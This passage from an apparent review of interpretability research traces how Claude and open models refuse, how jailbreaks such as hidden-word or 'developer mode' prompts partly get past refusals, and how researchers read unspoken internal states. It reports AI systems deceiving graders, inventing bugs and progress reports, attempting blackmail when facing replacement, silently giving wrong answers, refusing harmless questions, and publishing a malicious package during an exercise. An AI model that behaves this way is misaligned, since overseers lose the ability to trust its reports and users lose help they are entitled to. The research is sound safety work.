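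The graphs have two limitations that matter for dangerous prompts. They show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. They also include only active features, so they can't directly explain why a model didn't refuse.

### From specific dangers to a refusal

Some requests are dangerous only because of how their parts combine. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Claude will advertise either product alone, so it has to connect the two to recognise the danger. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the attribution graph back from that word. They then tested the path they found by ablating important features in it, which bypassed the refusal.

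To find out whether other refusals follow a similar path, they looked at the transcoder's connection weights, which are the same for every prompt. The connections suggest three stages:

1. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, respond mostly to ordinary documents about those dangers.
2. These feed general "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of danger but mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful.
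3. The harmful-request features feed refusal features deeper in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from a refusal benchmark called Sorry-Bench. Several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals, and these features were strongly connected to one another. They fell loosely into several groups, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no test. This fits the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

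Yeo and colleagues' method could not separate general recognition of danger from refusal in Gemma and Llama. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, general recognition of danger seems to be a separate stage.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general concept of a harmful request. They support this by reporting that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is indirect, because if refusal features fire mainly in conversations, a dictionary trained without conversations would miss them even if the model had learned them in pretraining.

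### A jailbreak that worked for one sentence

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a direct request for instructions to make a bomb. In the graph for that refusal, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate harmful-request features, which lead the model to begin its refusal with "I".

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a jailbreak that hid the word in a harmless-looking phrase. The model had to assemble the word from its letters and explain how to make the object, without reasoning first. It wrote the word, gave one sentence of general information, and then said it could not provide detailed instructions.

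The model's first output was the word "bomb", but the graph suggests that it wrote this without first understanding the request and deciding to comply. Separate groups of features each computed part of the spelling and raised the probability of the right output, but the model never combined them into a representation of the word, so it effectively could not recognise the subject before writing it. This also fits its spelling mistakes, since it had roughly a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong.

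Once the model had written the word, it could read it like any other text, but it still did not refuse. The graphs for the next few words contain mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. Because graphs leave out inactive features, Lindsey and colleagues searched separately for features related to harmful requests. They found two plausible ones that were active at the word, but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength in the direct request.

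Their explanation is that the model had represented the subject (a bomb) and the form of the request (how to make something), but attention had not yet joined the two. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb just after the model had written "bomb". Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse at once. Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of an immediate refusal to only 6% at most, at any strength the researchers tried. The model therefore seems to have lacked the connection between the subject and the request, not just a strong enough representation of the subject.

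The model made the connection itself when it began its answer by restating the task. The features for making a bomb then reached about 80% of their strength in the direct request. But by this time the model had started a sentence, and its chance of refusing depended heavily on how far it had got:

| Point in the reply | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| Just after the hidden word | Negligible |
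| After restating the task | About 5% |
| After the first word of the instructions | About 30% |
| After naming the first material | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
| Start of the next sentence | The model refuses |

Lindsey and colleagues attribute this pattern to pressure towards consistency and correct grammar. The 30% chance fits their explanation, because at that point the model could still finish the sentence with a vague phrase and add that it would not go into detail. Once it had named a material, nearly every likely next word continued the list. A full stop ended this pressure, and the model began its refusal with "However". In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combined with features for the start of a new sentence.

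When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped producing "However" and refused directly with "I". When they let attention change too, it kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore matter, but mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph does not show. A version of the prompt that kept the model from ending its sentence was somewhat more effective at getting it to comply, which fits the explanation.

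The result shows that a model can recognise harm before it refuses. For part of one sentence, features for bomb-making were strongly active while the model kept answering. The result also fits what Chua and colleagues saw in CodeAttack, where the harm signal appeared only in the response.

### A refusal for the wrong reason

Lindsey and colleagues had also tried disguising the word by spelling it out letter by letter. This attempt failed, and they planned to use it as a baseline for the jailbreak that had partly worked. They expected to find that the model had come closer to complying with the spelled-out request than with the direct one. The graph showed otherwise, according to an informal account Anthropic published in April 2025.

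At first the graph looked much like the one for the direct request. The model joined the letters into "bomb", which activated weapon features and then harmful-request features, which led to the "I" that begins a refusal. But the researchers found no active features specifically for making a bomb, and the word "make" had very little influence. If the graph was right, the model should also refuse when asked how to detect a bomb.

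The researchers tried it, and the model did refuse. It even opened with the same sentence, which wrongly implied that the user had asked for help creating one. The harmless question got very different replies depending on how they presented the word:

| How the prompt presented the word | Question about making a bomb | Question about detecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refused | Answered |
| Hidden in a phrase | Partly answered | Answered |
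| Spelled out letter by letter | Refused | Refused |

The spelled-out word made the model more cautious than the plain word did. If the researchers had looked only at the replies to the dangerous question, they would have seen two similar refusals and had no reason to try the harmless version.

The graph did not show why the spelling had this effect. One "bomb" feature fed several harmful-request features, but it can't be the whole cause because it was more active on the plain question about detection, which the model answered. The researchers traced the other inputs to the earliest harmful-request features and mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

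They had more success in explaining why the model misdescribed the question. Its opening words already signalled a refusal, so it had to name something that it would plausibly refuse. According to the graph, the word "creating" came from combining the subject of bombs with this need. The researchers tested the explanation by strongly suppressing each part:

- When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the model instead refused to identify particular people or groups.
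- When they suppressed the refusal features, the model wrote "bomb detection". This described the question correctly but is not a subject that it usually refuses.

Here the grammar of an unfinished sentence kept the model refusing, whereas in the partly successful jailbreak it kept the model complying. A model can begin a refusal for one reason and then write a different reason to complete the sentence, so the explanation in a refusal is poor evidence of what triggered it. Gemma 7B may have done this when Arditi and colleagues made it refuse a harmless question about yoga.

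Error nodes hid even more of the graph in another example from Ameisen and colleagues, in which the model refused a scrambled-text request for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. They suggest that the transcoder does badly on such text because the text differs so much from typical prompts. Many jailbreaks deliberately use unusual text, so attribution graphs may work worst on some of the attacks that researchers most want to understand.

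### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A model can also withhold help without saying so. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, an effect they call harm pressure.

On two-choice questions, 48.1% accuracy is close to guessing. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score near zero, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model was consistently trying to mislead the user. The model could also have withheld the correct answer on about half the questions and given it on the rest. The researchers wanted to know where the correct answer was lost.

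They started from an account of how the model normally answers multiple-choice questions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had filled in part of what attribution graphs leave out, by explaining why an attention head attends to one token and not another. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier one. Each pair of vectors produces a score, and the head takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. Because both vectors depend on features, the researchers can divide the score into contributions from pairs of features:

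score = sum of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × weight of the pair) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "correct answer" feature is active on the right option. At the end of the prompt, another feature represents the need for a multiple-choice answer. Together, the two features raise the right option's score in certain attention heads, which copy its letter forward.

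Harm pressure could interfere with this process in at least three ways, and the researchers tested each.

In most cases, the model still represented which answer was right. If it had represented the wrong answer as correct, the "correct answer" feature should have moved to the wrong option. The feature did become weaker overall, but it was still stronger on the right option for about 93% of the questions.

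Under harm pressure, the heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error had already started in attention. If a later step had reversed the choice, the heads would still have attended to the right option.

**Refusal features might interfere with attention**, and the evidence supports this explanation. One feature that stood out, called "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary conversations when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the multiple-choice questions, it acted on the query side of the attention heads that select the answer.

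The "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, but its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. Its pairing with harm detection strongly lowered the attention score, with an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. The mechanism seems to turn attention away from whichever option appears harmful, which is often the correct answer given the user's stated purpose, rather than from the correct answer as such.

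In this invented example, the pair that selects correct answers has a weight of +3, and the pair that avoids harm has a weight of −4. Harm detection has a strength of 0.9 on the correct option and 0.1 on the wrong one, and every other active feature has a strength of 1. The last column gives the real results for the 129 questions.

| Situation | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option | Measured accuracy |
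|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 | −0.4 | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Harm detection raised to 1 on the wrong option | −0.6 | −4 | 81% |
| Harm detection removed from the correct option | 3 | −0.4 | No consistent recovery |

Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. The 81% result is more surprising because making the wrong option seem more harmful improved the model's answers. This makes sense if the heads compare the two options and select the one that seems less dangerous.

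Making the correct option seem less harmful did not work consistently, although the same reasoning predicts that it should. One possible reason is that several features detect harm, so raising one may be enough to make an option seem dangerous, but making it seem safe may require suppressing them all. The harm features also had to be changed in earlier layers and in more of them, which suggests that the model builds up its assessment of harm gradually. Reconstruction error also interacted with "refuse and redirect", so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

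The base model kept its 100% accuracy when the prompt stated a harmful purpose, so later training must have created the effect, either by adding the mechanism or by applying an existing one to new situations. The researchers found signs of similar interactions in two other cases. When users describe medical symptoms, the model tends to recommend a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis, and when they ask for a fake invoice, it offers a template for a legitimate one.

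In those two cases the user can see that the model has changed the task, but a wrong letter in a multiple-choice answer gives no such sign. Counting refusals would miss this kind of withholding, and testing the model's knowledge with alarming questions could underestimate what it knows.

### Which tokens and features explain a jailbreak

Tracing a prompt by hand takes time, and researchers can easily choose examples that make a good story. Two studies from 2026 automatically searched open models for the tokens and features that matter most.

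Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest change that would make a successful jailbreak fail. They started with 10,800 prompts from 35 jailbreak methods. For each model, they kept cases where it refused the original request but answered the disguised version. Their method, LOCA, then repeats three steps:

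1. It estimates which change to one SAE direction at one token would bring the model's first output word closest to the refusal of the original request.
2. It makes that change by copying the amount of that direction from the original prompt. If a token has 0.5 of a direction in the jailbreak and the matching token has 2.0 in the original, it becomes 2.0.
3. It recalculates the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

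In Llama 3.1 8B, 6 to 8 changes in an early layer were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about 9, Qwen3 8B about 10 and Gemma 2 2B about 12, usually in later layers. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Yeo and colleagues', generally failed even with 20 changes. Both chose all the changes at once and averaged the estimated effects over tokens, which suggests that the position and combination of changes matter.

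The best positions depended on the layer. In early layers of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's request, with no clear preference for words or punctuation. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards the markers that close the user's turn and selected almost only punctuation. The shift to punctuation is partly automatic, because Kumar and Ahuja count those markers as punctuation. But the shift towards the end of the prompt agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations there reflect whether the model will refuse. Lindsey and colleagues also found that harmful-request features often activated on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply.

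In one example, a prompt disguised a request about illegal weapons by telling Llama that it was in a special developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the marker that introduces the assistant, and the other weakened a feature for requests to write code at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the disguise both suppressed a sign of harm and made the request look like a harmless programming task. An account based only on a harm direction would miss the second effect.

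The explanation was less clear in layer 3. It took five changes, some to features whose labels were about generic text or descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature that seemed to respond to harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread this feature.

Their results also depend on using the first word of the reply as a stand-in for refusal. In 10.0% of the eligible Llama cases and 5.5% of the eligible Gemma 2 2B cases, the refused request and the successful jailbreak led to the same first word, so the method had almost nothing to correct. LOCA also worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the position of a change in the jailbreak matters, but which word of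 the original request supplies the signal may not matter much.

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, looked instead for features that make answers more harmful. They used 265 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They identified the tokens most closely related to each prompt's harmful subject, grouped the features active on those tokens, and strengthened each group. A language model then scored the resulting answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

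Groups of features found from the single most relevant token had about as much effect as groups found from all the relevant tokens. The effects were strongest in layers 14 to 25 of the model's 26. Overall, 17.4% of the steered answers scored as more harmful than the model's normal answer. When Das and colleagues rewrote the prompts to be harmless and strengthened the same features, the figure was 6.0%.

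They interpret the difference as evidence that the features are largely specific to the harmful prompts. But a harmful prompt also gives a disrupted model more opportunity to say something harmful. Disruption seems to have played a part, because for one prompt about financial crime, the effective features had labels about weather forecasts, graphics programming and mathematical symbols. A test with random features, like the one Vetter and colleagues used for persona features, would show how much of the effect depends on the features chosen.

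Das and colleagues describe the answers as moving from refusal to compliance, but their main experiments appear to use the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no refusal training. Steering had little effect on the chat version of the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the early and middle layers were more sensitive than the late ones. The study therefore gives some evidence that a single word can lead researchers to relevant features, but much weaker evidence about how jailbreaks overcome safety training.

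### How far a few traced prompts generalise

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published on Claude 3.5 Haiku come from these successes, so they are not a representative sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers present the case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They suspect, but cannot guarantee, that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

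The best-supported finding is the path from specific dangers to refusal, which draws on 200 prompts and resembles what Yeo and colleagues found in two other models. The evidence for harm pressure comes from 129 questions and a clear intervention, but only one model and one format. The account of the jailbreak is based on a single prompt and close variants of it. With the original wording, the model had only about a 5% chance of refusing soon after restating the task. Replacing one word in the harmless-looking phrase made refusal at that point highly likely.

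That jailbreak also depended on the model answering immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first could assemble the hidden word and recognise the request before answering. The pressure to finish a sentence may be more general, since it appeared in both the partial compliance and the mistaken refusal. The researchers have not measured how often it determines the outcome.

Researchers outside Anthropic have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of its general findings. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, the graph of one refusal does not show the rule by which a model refuses. Researchers need to compare many graphs to find such rules.

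Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) made an early attempt at this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, comparing Llama 2 7B's graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. An attack's success correlated with changes in the strongest paths through the graph (r = 0.46), but not significantly with how much the graph changed overall, how many features the attack weakened or how many new features appeared. Removing the three most important features did not stop any of the successful attacks.

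These results are hard to interpret because only four attacks succeeded, and one of those answers began with words typical of a refusal. The prompts in a pair could also be about quite different subjects, so some of the changes in the graphs may have come from the change of subject rather than the attack. The study does not show that successful jailbreaks share a recognisable pattern, but it is too small to rule one out.

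For safety checks, what the graphs miss matters more than what they show. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations, so they would treat finding no sign of danger as only slight evidence that a model was safe.

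## What do models register without saying it?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers under harm pressure, users had no sign that it was withholding anything. Newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, but that reasoning can also leave things out. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers published two methods that translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs. With either method, researchers can find concepts they had not thought to look for.

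### From an activation to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduced the J-lens. The method estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text. It has four steps:

1. Take the activation at one layer and one token. Work out how a small change to each of its numbers would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. The results form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
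2. Average these matrices over the positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. This leaves one matrix for the layer.
3. Multiply a new activation by this matrix. Then multiply the result by the model's output matrix, which converts final-layer activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the scores and read the top words.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

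lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, t is the token where it changes, and t′ is the token where the researchers measure the effect. W_U is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Averaging separates what an activation generally makes a model more likely to write from what one prompt happens to do with it. Suppose that one direction represents danger, and that the first of three prompts asks for a blue label on anything dangerous. These invented figures show how a small increase along the direction changes the scores of two words:

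| | Effect on "unsafe" | Effect on "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0 |

On the first prompt alone, "blue" would come out on top. The average keeps "unsafe" and cancels "blue".

An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian matrix and applies the output matrix directly to a middle-layer activation. The two methods agree in the last few layers. Earlier layers store information along different directions, and there the logit lens often gives words that make no sense.

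The J-lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, so researchers can also use it for steering. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high just before it answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". Only about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare this set with the contents of conscious thought, but take no position on whether models experience anything.

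### Danger recognised before the reply

To see when a model registers a danger, the J-lens researchers used a prompt like Sofroniew and colleagues' one about a safe or dangerous dose of Tylenol. They read the activation at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything, in a trained assistant and in the base model it came from:

| Model | Top words at 1,000 mg | Top words at 8,000 mg |
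|---|---|---|
| Assistant | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |
| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |

The same pattern appeared in ten prompts where a user casually describes something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Words like "danger" and "toxic" were at or near the top of the assistant's list while it was still processing the user's message. In the base model, they typically appeared only once the reply began, although both models wrote similar replies. Assistant training therefore seems to make the safety assessment happen earlier, during the user's message, so a monitor could read it before the model writes anything.

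A second case involved a prompt injection, text planted in a document or web page to manipulate the model that reads it. During an audit, another AI system invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and Claude looked up interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up search results containing allegations that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. As Claude read them, the J-lens words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Claude had apparently recognised the trick, but it did not warn the user. It ignored the results and reported invented research progress.

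In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word about deception.

A long transcript has thousands of tokens, each with a list of words at every layer, so someone looking for a sinister word after the fact will often find one. Tests that fix the words in advance are more convincing than such examples. In one test, researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and counted deception words such as "trick" and "secretly" in the lists at the start of each reply. The words were common in this model and almost absent from a comparison model.

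But the words were already common earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating and before the coding practice in which it learned to cheat. The signal may therefore reflect what a model has learned about as well as what it is disposed to do.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only in tests will look safer than it is. In the blackmail scenario, Claude is about to be replaced and learns of an executive's affair. The J-lens words for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this scenario included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

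The researchers collected words of this second kind and ablated their directions in the layers where the J-lens works best. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation:

| | Normal run | Test-recognition words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

In the normal runs, Claude typically began its reasoning by identifying the scenario as a test of its ethics. After the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, but in the great majority of runs it still refused to blackmail anyone, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Evaluation awareness therefore contributed to its good behaviour but was not the main cause. Ablating an equal number of unrelated words would help test whether some of the 13 blackmail attempts happened because the ablation disrupted the model.

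In Anthropic's steering tests before the 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour also became somewhat more common when researchers weakened the model's recognition of tests. In the emotion experiments, an earlier version of the model attempted blackmail in well over 7% of runs even without steering. The prompts differed, but the released version seems less likely to attempt blackmail even when it takes the situation to be real.

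### Unspoken objections and unspoken principles

A model can have a strong internal signal that a reply conflicts with its preference without revealing the conflict in what it writes. The J-lens researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" ranked high in the J-lens list, much higher than when they imposed the option Claude preferred. Yet Claude went on to argue for the imposed choice in 88% of cases, compared with only 3% when they imposed a factual error.

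In another experiment, the unspoken words did affect behaviour. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. When they tested the model without asking for a reflection, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" now appeared in its J-lens lists.

In the first test, an assistant had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. The second gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead users. Higher scores mean more dishonesty:

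| | Invented bug | Misleading role |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Before training, ethics words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, ethics words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, ablating the words removed nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the untrained model, which is good evidence that the training worked through those words. The result of the second test is less clear, because the ablation left much of the improvement in place and also made the untrained model more dishonest.

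### What the J-lens can't read

The J-lens can only show concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, so a reader has to notice that they belong together. A plan with no short name might not be recognisable.

The list also doesn't show how its concepts relate to one another. "User", "threat" and "police" could mean that the user is making a threat, has received one, or is writing a crime story.

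In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the words that the averaged matrix produces are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the matrix fails to read them because they are so far from the output. The last few layers mostly show the next word. In the layers between, some of the word lists still make no sense.

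The most serious gap for safety is that the J-lens can miss behaviour that has become automatic. Claude can use the tense of a passage to continue it correctly without "past" appearing in the J-lens list, though the word appears when someone asks about the tense. A harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might also be missing from the list. The researchers therefore recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts, which takes little compute, but would not rely on it to show that a model has no hidden plan.

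### Planting a concept and asking the model to name it

Researchers could also ask a model what it is thinking about. To find out how reliable its answers are, they need to know beforehand what is in its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore added a concept's direction to a model's activations, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. This test is called concept injection.

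At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported a planted concept when there was none. A positive answer is therefore informative, but a denial is not, because the model often missed concepts that had been planted.

In a variant of the experiment, the J-lens researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have noticed something, so the model only had to name it. It named the planted word in about 54% of trials. Because the model would name something even with nothing planted, this figure has no false-alarm rate and isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20%. With nothing planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which was also among the top J-lens words while it read the question.

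The researchers then looked for the part of a concept's representation that lets the model report it. They split each concept's direction into a J-lens part, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They repeated the experiment in which "Soccer" became "Rugby", with both parts scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A model therefore cannot report most of what it represents about a concept, and it could answer a question about its internal state honestly and still leave out something important.

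### Translating activations into paragraphs

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it encodes the activation as text instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

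Both start as copies of the model under study. Copies have no practice at this task and at first write nonsense, so the researchers began by training them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, the verbalizer earned a higher reward the closer the reconstructor came to the original activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

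For example, if the error averages 0.3 and the distance averages 1, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would score 0. The first stage of training typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could have raised this score by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

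The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned drinking vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", as if the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated. They searched for such examples and found them.

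The J-lens showed no Russian words before "vodka" in the same transcript. The lens may have missed the signal, or the autoencoder may have produced a false one. The autoencoder result has some independent support, because the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude told the user 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that Claude had worked out its own answer before calling the tool and relied on it more than on the tool's.

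The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. The model had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code) in a task, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but it never wrote this down.

### Made-up detail

The descriptions also contain many false statements, some of which can be checked against the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names, and names more often than quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean royal history, the autoencoder's description included a historical source that the passage does not mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes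 and distrust isolated details.

Nobody can check a statement about the model's thoughts this way. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could add plausible information that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

Researchers outside Anthropic tested how far the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start of training. They used the published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. First they added the same irrelevant opinion about ancient Carthage to every summary. Later training removed it quickly, since a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. Then they trained another autoencoder on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false:

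| Starting summaries | FVE after training | True statements at the start | True statements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although the descriptions from one contained almost nothing true. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. Both sets of descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

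Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than these small ones, but only about 64% of its statements about themes and 24% of its statements about details held up. It also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on everything a model does would take too much compute.

### Counting silent recognition of tests

Because single descriptions are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness over whole sets of transcripts. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model check whether the description of any token treated the situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The rate for real programming sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both were conversations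 about designing evaluations.

Nobody knows what Claude took each situation to be, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction when they changed the situation. The J-lens researchers later repeated these checks with a simpler score: how high "fictional" and "simulation" ranked compared with 100 unrelated words.

| Check | Autoencoder | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real programming sessions | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% | Higher on 12 of 16 tests |
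| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Moved as expected on all six tests | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to seem more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 tests | Lower on all 11, clearly so on eight |

Because the methods agree, the signal is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them. But the percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as sampling 50 tokens, and are useful only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected less awareness than Claude stated, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from the sentences where Claude stated it.

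Anthropic now publishes figures of this kind with its new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal readings linked test recognition to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake. An ablation like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help distinguish these effects.

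### Did Claude know that its targets were real?

The second possibility became a practical question in 2026, after Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) focuses mainly on Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout the incident, Claude described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

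Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to check whether Claude's activations indicated something different from what it wrote. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" showed up at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Claude referred to a simulation (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not.

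The researchers interrupted Claude to ask about possible harm. In 4% of the cases where it answered that there was none, the autoencoder repeatedly described a model building an excuse to continue. Anthropic points out that Claude was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, and the autoencoder may only have been describing that argument. The company calls the internal evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. It would help to know how often the autoencoder produces "this is real" descriptions when a model really is in a simulation.

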